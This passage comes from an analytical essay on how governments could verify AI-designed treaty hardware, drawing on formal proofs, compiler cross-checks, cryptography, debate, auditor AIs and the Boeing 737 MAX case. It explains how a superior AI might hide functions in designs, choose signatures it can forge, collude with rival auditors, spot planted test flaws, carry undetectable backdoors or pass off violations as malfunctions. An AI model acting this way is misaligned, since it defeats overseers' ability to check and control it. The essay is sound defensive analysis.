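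The governments could add a second rule that nothing visible from outside may depend on a secret, but somebody has to list what is visible. For example, a device with a four-digit passcode might give the same reply, "no", to every wrong guess. A proof that covers only the replies will show no leak. But if the device compares the digits one at a time and stops at the first mismatch, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first digit is right. An outsider with a stopwatch can find each digit in at most ten tries, so the whole code takes at most 40 tries instead of 10,000.

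Reviewers could add timing, power, heat, radio waves and sound to the list, but a designer who knew more physics than they do might use something they left out.

### Can proofs control machines that people do not understand?

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proofs can let people use machines far more capable than themselves. Since a proof is easier to check than to find, a powerful AI can write both the program and the proof, while people rely only on the rule they wrote and a small checker. Even the most intelligent AI cannot do what is mathematically impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that has sensors to detect tampering and refuses to run any program without a proof that it obeys the rules. They also hope that AI can turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is much easier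 to prove things about.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, and someone has to supply a model that connects the symbols to the world. He thinks no model is accurate enough for many of the dangers that matter most, such as the misuse of machines that make DNA. Even a good model would need precise measurements of the actual machine, and somebody could alter the machine the next day. A government that checks a proof about a physical device therefore also needs people to keep inspecting the device.

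Tegmark and Omohundro are right that proof can work for the code that counts signatures in an enforcement chip. People can write the rule on one page, and a proof covers every possible input, however strange the AI's code looks. Dickson's doubts about proof are justified for the sealed enclosure around the chip. Proving that nobody can open it undetected would require a model of every tool anyone might use, including tools only the AI has thought of. Similarly, a proof based only on the wiring diagram of Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit would have been wrong, because the circuit relied on physical effects that the diagram didn't show.

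Some physical claims need much less modelling. If a chip answers a radio message within a thousandth of a second, it must be less than about 150 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back and even a superintelligence could not make it travel faster than light. This argument holds only if the clock is accurate and the right chip answered. Governments could look for similar rules that rest on a few well-tested facts about physics.

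Proofs based on imperfect models can still be useful, despite Dickson's objection. In a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, professional attackers were given access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which ran on seL4, to test whether they could break out of it. They could crash that part but could not reach the flight controls from there. The proof had left them with far fewer ways to attack, although it did not cover much of the hardware. An AI that designed both the program and the hardware would have more options than those attackers, since it could make one of the proof's assumptions false.

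Dickson also doubted that AI would improve such models in time to help. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, which removes one practical obstacle to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. But the Navier–Stokes result is about an idealised fluid, and an engineer still has to measure how coolant flows through a particular server.

### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

A compiler must translate even a proved program before a chip can run it. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, warned that reading a program's source code cannot show that it is safe if the tools that process it are untrustworthy. Britain and Norway wrote a version of their warhead detector's software in assembly code with this problem in mind.

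David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a test called diverse double-compiling. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can compile their own source code. The test needs that source code, the suspect compiler and a second compiler from an unrelated developer. Reviewers then take four steps:

1. They compile the source code with the suspect compiler and confirm that the result is an identical copy of it.
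2. They compile the same source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler, which we can call A.
3. They compile the source code once more, this time with A. This produces compiler B.
4. They compare B with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

A will be a different file from the suspect compiler, because the second compiler translates differently. But if neither compiler has been tampered with, A and the suspect compiler both carry out the instructions in the same source code, so they should behave identically and produce exactly the same file when they translate the same text. The suspect compiler's output in step 1 was a copy of itself, so B should be a copy of it too. If the suspect compiler contains a hidden function that is absent from the source code, B will not have it and the two files will differ.

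The second compiler can be slow and old-fashioned, as long as it has no hidden function that matches the suspect compiler's. Each compiler must also produce the same output every time from the same input, because even a date stamp would make the files differ. In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, Wheeler used an Intel compiler to test GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and got an exact match. A deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler failed the test.

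Governments could take the second compiler from an archive and run it on an old computer. No advanced AI could have planted anything in either, as with Kütt and Glaser's 1970s processor. A match would show only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If the AI had hidden a function in the source code, both versions would contain it, and reviewers would have to find it by reading the code or demanding a proof about it.

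### Unproved assumptions in cryptography

A rule that a chip runs only signed programs offers little protection if somebody can forge signatures. Nobody has proved that forgery is infeasible for any signature method in ordinary use. These methods rely on mathematical problems that appear hard because experts have tried for years to solve them and failed. A proof that forgery is infeasible would settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science.

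The fingerprints that data-centre monitors would use as commitments have a similar weakness. There are far more possible files than the 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 fingerprints, so some different files must share a fingerprint. Inspectors would be relying on nobody being able to find two such files.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack that its unreleased Claude models had found. The attack is an algorithm for future quantum computers that targets structured lattices, the mathematical problems behind two American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Governments chose these standards because they expected them to withstand quantum computers, so ML-DSA would be a natural choice for a treaty chip. The attack has no practical effect on ML-DSA today. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026)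 reports that a review group of 21 researchers estimated the number of quantum operations needed to break current systems this way. That number has at least 302 digits, compared with 18 for the age of the universe in seconds.

The reviewers expect someone to improve the attack. They recommend combining methods that rest on different mathematics and want the American standards agency to approve a wider variety of them, even if some are less efficient, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Three other papers that Anthropic released the same day increased confidence in unstructured lattices, a slower alternative. Anthropic had also published an attack in July on HAWK, a signature method that was a candidate for standardisation.

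Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had found cryptographic weaknesses and restricted access to them, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies have told the US government about the weaknesses. There are sensible reasons not to publish them, but a Chinese engineer reviewing a treaty chip would now have to wonder whether the Americans already knew how to forge its signatures.

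An AI designer could know of attacks that neither government had heard of. It could write an honest specification, design a chip that meets it exactly and supply a valid proof, but choose a signature method it knew how to break. The chip would pass all three checks because it would contain no hidden function, yet the AI could still sign any program it liked.

People should therefore choose the cryptography themselves. They could require every program to carry three signatures that rest on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break all three. One could depend only on fingerprints, which researchers have studied for decades. This would make the signatures longer and slower to check, but a chip checks them only when it loads a program.

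For some messages, governments can avoid relying on any unproved assumptions. Suppose a government and its own monitoring device share two secret random numbers, 13 and 50. To send the message 7, the device calculates 13 × 7 + 50 = 141, divides by the prime number 101 and attaches the remainder, 40. A forger who sees 7 and 40 needs the remainder for 8, which is 53, to send 8 instead. But 7 and 40 fit 101 pairs of secret numbers, and each pair gives a different remainder for 8, so the forger can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. More intelligence or computing power will not improve those odds. With a 39-digit prime, the chance falls below 1 in 10³⁸.

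The device needs fresh secret numbers for every message and must keep them safe inside the rival's building. Anyone who can check a message this way can also forge one. The method therefore suits a tap that reports to its own government, but it can't replace the signatures on software that several rival states must approve.

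## Weaker AI systems as auditors

Proofs cover only what people can specify, so governments would need another way to examine the rest of a design. They could give the job to an older or smaller AI that they have better reason to trust than the designer. The designer can't have trained an AI that existed before it did. The auditor could also read a million-line chip description much faster than a team of engineers.

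The auditor has to be honest enough to report what it finds, and capable enough to find what a far more capable system has hidden. These requirements conflict. Governments would trust an older, weaker AI partly because it can't plan an elaborate deception, but the same weakness may prevent it from recognising one.

An auditor's honesty matters less when it finds a flaw, because it can hand over the input that triggers a hidden function and engineers can test that input in a simulation. But if it reports that it found nothing, governments have to take its word for it. They could therefore let any AI search for flaws, but should give weight to a clean report only if the auditor is honest and capable. The auditor would also need computers that the designer had never controlled, which China's older models lacked in *AI 2027*.

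### Finding flaws in code and chips

AI auditors already find many hidden functions in ordinary software. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless "skills", packages of instructions that people install to give an AI agent new abilities. One standard scanner caught 91 per cent of the malicious skills but also flagged 49 of the harmless ones. A new system caught 85 per cent and flagged only five harmless ones. It scanned each skill, ran it under restrictions and had an AI weigh the evidence. Running the skills improved the results more than any other single addition.

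If an auditor did equally well on a chip description divided into 10,000 modules, it would raise about 830 false alarms, which engineers could work through. It would also have a 15 per cent chance of missing the one module that mattered.

Other tools greatly reduce how much people have to read. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, which looks for backdoors in new software releases. Releases of PHP, a programming language used for websites, differed by about two million lines on average, and Lily's reports pointed reviewers to 11 of those lines. But reviewers of an entirely new chip would have no earlier version to compare it with.

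*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) addresses how to find a hidden function among a circuit's gates when somebody has put it into the circuit's readable description and reviewers have no trusted chip for comparison. An equivalence checker cannot solve this problem. AI has also found accidental flaws that experts missed, such as one of the recent bugs in Lean's kernel. But none of these cases involved a designer far more capable than the auditor.

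### Overseeing a stronger system

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how an overseer's chances of success change as its opponent becomes more capable. They had language models play four games against one another, pairing stronger and weaker models in every combination.

The researchers measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven, since 1/(1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. They then gave each model two ratings in each oversight game, one as overseer and one as opponent, and fitted lines showing how these rose with general ability.

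| Game | What the opponent tries to do | What the overseer tries to do | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers and eliminate them | Identify the culprit and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge to accept an assigned answer | Judge which of two answers is correct | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a function in a program that passes its usual tests | Recognise that the program is suspicious | 10.0% |
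| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

The gap in the table is in general ability. The predictions also allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of four steps that each work 90 per cent of the time would work only 66 per cent of the time.

Debate's 51.7 per cent, though much higher than the rates for the other games, is almost no better than chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Backdoor Code is the game most like auditing a chip. Its 10 per cent is a prediction from the fitted lines, but in the actual matches even the strongest opponents beat the weakest overseers little more than half the time. More capable opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and they were no better at hiding the working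 ones. However, the programs were short, and people could often spot the backdoors easily. A superintelligent designer would presumably be good at both writing and hiding backdoors, and the gap between it and its overseer might be far more than 400 points.

### How debate helps a limited judge

Governments might narrow the gap by having other strong AIs criticise the design before a weaker judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest between two equally capable AIs. Both answer the same question, then take turns making a limited number of short statements. A judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The contest is zero-sum, so each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

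Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, one more than the true figure. The judge has no time to count them. Bob asks how many lie below 500,000, and Alice correctly answers 41,538. She must then claim 36,961 for the upper half, which Bob says is wrong. Alice has to divide the upper half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which Alice says is prime and Bob says is not. The judge only has to do some additions and test that one number.

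Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge with limited computing time can check an answer alone if it comes with evidence that is quick to verify, such as the factors of a number. Such problems form the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE probably contains far more problems than NP. One example is whether any sequence of inputs can put a digital circuit into a forbidden state, which is very close to what a treaty auditor needs to know.

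The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy. In their first small experiment, a program shown six pixels of a handwritten digit recognised the digit 59 per cent of the time without debate and 89 per cent of the time with it.

### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater can take advantage of an opponent's limited computing power. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of the ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which. If Bob challenges the wrong one, he loses.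 A designer could similarly divide a chip into ten blocks and claim that each is harmless. The judge could run the quick test on Alice's number, but there is no such test for most questions about a chip.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules that let an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form people can judge, and for a large chip that argument would be enormous.

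*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that does not require Bob to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks one and bets that his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge. If Alice bets in the right direction, she earns more the further Bob's estimate was from the truth.

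Bob can give each claim about the ten ranges a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which claim is false, so she will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten and tries again, his error shrinks to about one point. She gains little from a flaw she can't locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, defeat a dishonest prover using a comparable amount of computing.

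The guarantee for an honest prover is weaker and covers only arguments that can withstand small doubts about their parts. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion survives a few faulty studies. The claim that a chip has no hidden function is much more fragile, because one bad block makes it false. Suppose Alice divides a harmless chip into 1,000 blocks and Bob gives each a 99.9 per cent chance of being clean. If his doubts are independent, his estimates imply only a 37 per cent chance that the whole chip is clean, and Alice may lose even though she is right. She could reduce the problem by supplying overlapping evidence, such as tests that each cover many blocks. Rejecting a good chip is safer than accepting a bad one, but governments would still need to find a chip they could install.

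The theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined this tolerance for small doubts incorrectly. Three of the current authors found and corrected the mistake, which is the sort that a specification check is meant to catch.

### Debate in experiments

Experiments on debate before 2025 gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped when the debaters could see evidence hidden from the judge, but much less when the judge could see it too. Treaty auditors would be in the second situation because they would have the whole blueprint.

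Elasky and colleagues therefore gave weak AI judges complete programming and logic puzzles, along with a stronger AI's solutions. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticisms instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement added almost nothing. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that governments could ask for just one independent critique of each part of a design and then test every specific objection.

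People may gain more from debate than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between two statements about unfamiliar science, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief, so the gain reflects real correction. But random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, and no government should accept a treaty chip on a judgement that is right 58 per cent of the time.

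The AI judges were more accurate throughout, probably because they could already answer many of the questions unaided, but debate did not reliably help them. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what people would have to show before relying on an AI trained through debate to be honest. The AI must have become good at debating, this training must have made it mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and the setting must tolerate some errors. The last condition would be hard to meet if the AI were auditing a chip that governments were about to install in most of their data centres.

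### Shared blind spots

Governments could use several weak auditors if one is not enough. If each of five auditors misses 20 per cent of flaws, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss a given flaw is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

If 10 per cent of flaws fall in a shared blind spot, each auditor might still miss 20 per cent overall, but all five would miss the same 1,000 flaws out of 10,000. Adding a hundred more auditors with the same blind spot would not catch them. A hostile designer makes this worse because it can choose where to put a hidden function. If the designer knows the auditors well, even a very small blind spot may be enough to conceal it.

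Today's AI systems make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Governments that replaced their AI auditors with more accurate ones might therefore also get auditors whose errors are more alike.

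Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, it would never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

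Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Such disagreement is less likely in mathematics. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), so no system of voting among their answers could have solved them.

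The evidence is more encouraging for a task closer to auditing. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested leading models on checking whether AI agents had met written requirements. On coding tasks, the errors of three of the best models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, overlapped by only about 21 per cent, so a second or third auditor could catch many of the first one's mistakes on such tasks. Governments would have to measure the overlap for the kinds of flaws they cared about, and could do so only for flaws they already knew how to make.

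Auditors bought from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar errors in forecasts by three rival companies' models, and suggests this is because the companies train on much of the same internet text and refine their models in similar ways. An American and a Chinese auditor could share a blind spot for the same reasons. Equivalence checkers, trial runs and human engineers fail in other ways, so adding one of these would probably help more than adding a sixth language model. The compiler test uses an unrelated second compiler for the same reason.

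### When rival AI systems audit each other

The designers' rivals are probably the most able auditors available. American and Chinese superintelligences could examine each other's designs. Neither has to be honest in general, as long as it gains more from exposing a hidden function in the other's design than from concealing it.

Debate is set up to produce this incentive, because one side can win only if the other loses. But the judge controls only the prize for winning, and if the AIs want something else, both may do better by cooperating. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their version of debate assumes the debaters really compete, and that advanced systems might instead work together to deceive the judge.

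A simple calculation shows when collusion pays. Suppose that exposing a hidden function earns an AI a reward worth 1. If both AIs stay silent, each gets *B* from their secret bargain. If the other AI talks, the silent one gets nothing. An AI that thinks its partner will stay silent with probability *q* does better by colluding if

*q* × *B* > 1.

The AI needs to be more than 50 per cent confident in its partner if the bargain is worth 2, but only just over 0.1 per cent confident if it is worth 1,000. In *AI 2027*, the bargain is worth a large share of the resources in space, and it is hard to see how a government's reward could compete with that.

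Governments might do better by making collusion harder. They could keep the auditors from communicating and use many of them, since it takes only one to expose the flaw. If ten auditors each had a 90 per cent chance of staying silent and decided independently, all ten would stay silent only 35 per cent of the time. But ten copies of one system would probably all make the same decision, so the chance of all ten staying silent would remain close to 90 per cent.

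Collusion may also be impossible to detect. Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same answer, because they don't want to train an AI to defend falsehoods. But if both AIs report that a chip is clean, the judge has no argument to follow and can't tell honest agreement from collusion. Governments could plant known flaws in the designs to see whether the auditors report them, but a capable auditor might recognise the test and report only those flaws.

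Rivals also have a motive to make false accusations, for example to delay a device that favours the other side. Governments can guard against this by requiring a demonstration that their own engineers can repeat. Without one, they may have ambiguous evidence and no good way to decide whom to believe, as in Veld's fictional scenario.

### Hidden functions in the auditor

An auditor might itself contain a hidden function that makes it misreport designs with a certain harmless-looking pattern of gates and report honestly on all others. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant a hidden function in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that no efficient test of the classifier's answers can find it. It also proves, under such assumptions,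 that in certain simple kinds of model the function can be hidden even from efficient tests with full access to the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) pursues a stronger form of concealment that does not depend on the tester having limited computing power.

Governments therefore could not rely on testing an auditor they received from someone else. They could train their own, but they would have to control everything that goes into the training. For the simple models, a trainer can use the agreed method and data and still plant the hidden function by tampering with the random numbers that training uses. Two governments could prevent this by generating those numbers together, much as the devices on data-centre cables would. This precaution works only if the governments know how to train the model themselves. If they depend on a supplier's expertise,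 the problem is much harder, and further training may not remove what the supplier put in.

Another solution is to remove a hidden function without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a program does sums but keeps only the last two digits, so that 88 + 84 gives 72. It has a hidden function that makes it answer 27 + 45 wrongly. The user never asks for that sum directly. Instead, the user picks a random number, say 61, and takes three steps:

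1. The user asks for 27 + 61. The program answers 88.
2. The user asks for 45 − 61. The program answers 84, because −16 wraps round to 84.
3. The user asks for 88 + 84. The program answers 72, which is the correct result for 27 + 45.

The 61 that the user added to one number cancels the 61 subtracted from the other. The program never received 27 and 45 together, so the hidden function did not activate. It would have activated in the first step if the random number had been 45. If the program answered a random 15 per cent of all questions wrongly, all three steps would still be right about 61 per cent of the time. The user could repeat the steps with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

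The method works because the user can work out the answer to one sum from the answers to other, random sums. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of it for tasks whose correct answers are close to certain mathematical formulas, or depend on only a few features of the input. Their proofs rely on assumptions about the task but do not require the user to trust the model. A treaty device that counted calculations might qualify, because counting is addition. Judging whether part of a circuit looks suspicious has no known structure of this kind, so nobody can yet clean a general-purpose auditor this way.

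When the method works, the user gets correct answers but doesn't learn whether there was anything to remove. A government could then use a rival's device safely but would not know whether the rival had tried to cheat.

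## The Boeing 737 MAX and how a regulator's dependence shifts power

Governments that cannot check a design themselves may ask its designer to do part of the checking. Aviation regulators have worked this way for decades, usually with good results, but the arrangement failed badly in the well-documented case of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified flight-control software that it did not fully understand, and two of the airliners later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

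In some ways the FAA had an easy task. Human engineers designed the aircraft, the FAA employed people who could have understood the software, and nobody at Boeing wanted a crash. Governments auditing treaty machinery designed by AI could not count on any of these advantages.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA has to approve a new model's design before airlines can use it (a design check). It then has to certify that each aircraft built conforms to that design (a conformity check). The FAA has never had enough staff to do all this work, and the law lets it delegate tasks to manufacturers' employees. Under a programme that took full effect in 2009, Boeing chose, paid and supervised about 1,500 employees who acted for the FAA.

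The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification work had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks.

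The FAA intended to delegate familiar or low-risk items and keep for itself anything new or critical to safety. But it relied largely on Boeing to tell it which items were new or critical. The programme also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's experts. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

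### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

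Boeing had early evidence of the danger. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and the rules did not require them to.

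Boeing also had a strong financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. The discounts could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives agreed.

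In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speeds. Hours later, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Courthouse News reports that FAA flight-testing staff had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. The government's Inspector General faulted Boeing for not submitting documents about the changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Even Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later told congressional investigators that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

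Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says its employees repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system by name and described it as new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, suggests why these disclosures, if made, may not have helped much. Different groups within the FAA each received fragments of the information, so few people could understand what the whole system did. The reviewers thought that fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded a special examination, and that this would probably have shown that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls.

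The FAA knew MCAS existed, so it was not quite a hidden function. But the certifying engineers knew so little about what it could do that they did not examine it closely.

### Two crashes and a partial reform

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out that they should cut the power to the tail control, but the captain did not record this for the next crew. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

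The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed concealment by Boeing and "regulatory capture" at the FAA, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was milder, writing that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

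In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This is perhaps the most worrying finding for a treaty, because the process itself allowed a dangerous design. The MAX was a modified version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The rules for modified aircraft did not adequately address how changes would interact with the rest of the aircraft.

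Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can manoeuvre an aircraft without a pilot's command. It also gives the FAA a say in who represents it, penalises managers who interfere with those representatives, and stops the agency from delegating work on critical new features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. These measures sensibly address what went wrong with MCAS, but investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

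The FAA has since tightened its control over Boeing and then partly relaxed it. In 2019 it took back the job of certifying each new MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and the agency limited how many Boeing could build. The Inspector General later found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years, and that September it let the company certify some new aircraft again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. Alternating is a clever compromise because it lets the FAA compare its findings with Boeing's, but it covers only the check that each aircraft matches its approved design, and MCAS was a fault in the design itself.

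### Formal and real authority

The FAA always had the legal power to reject the MAX. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. A manager can overrule an employee but usually won't if the employee knows much more and the two want roughly the same things.

In their model, a principal (the manager) and an agent (the employee) can choose among several projects, some of them harmful, and neither knows at first which is which. Both investigate. The principal learns what she needs to know with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The agent therefore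 makes the decision in practice with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose an AI adviser understands 99 per cent of the choices about treaty machinery (*e* = 0.99). If a government's engineers understand half of them (*E* = 0.5), the AI in effect makes 0.5 × 0.99, or about 50 per cent, of the decisions. If the designs become harder and *E* falls to 0.05, the AI's share rises to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent, even though the government's legal powers haven't changed.

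Aghion and Tirole show that an agent gains real authority when the principal is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when several principals must agree before they can intervene. The FAA's Boeing office was certainly overloaded. Two rival governments in a hurry to sign a treaty would probably have all three problems. An agent may also share less information when his interests differ from those of a principal who can overrule him, which fits what Boeing's employees decided in 2013.

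The principal approves proposals she cannot judge only because she expects approval to be better than refusal. In the model, refusing is worth zero, and the agent's favourite project is worth more than zero to her on average because their interests partly coincide. That assumption is reasonable for most employees but may be false for an AI whose goals nobody can confirm, since a hostile design could be far worse than no treaty. A government that knows this should refuse, which leaves the AI with no real authority, however much it knows.

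The model also assumes that the principal knows when she is uninformed. FAA engineers who believed that MCAS was a modest extension of a familiar system had no reason to think they were uninformed. Governments could make the same mistake if an AI gave them a clear but misleading explanation of a chip.

### Five points of leverage

Whoever drafts the specification influences what auditors will look for. The FAA let Boeing approve about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how the company would show that the aircraft met the rules. It also exempted the MAX from a requirement for a modern cockpit alert system, after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive. An AI could similarly propose a definition of a forbidden training run that did not cover its own plans. Governments could reduce this risk by writing their own draft before seeing any design,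 then asking the AI to criticise the draft.

The power to explain an alarm may matter even more. Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin, and the FAA issued an emergency order the next day. Neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines three days after the order, after they asked for more information. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that about 15 more aircraft might crash over the fleet's lifetime if the software wasn't fixed, but the agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. HSToday reports that the Inspector General later found the FAA's response broadly in line with its usual procedures. Alarms in a monitored data centre would often be ambiguous, so an AI that explained them could present a violation as a malfunction.

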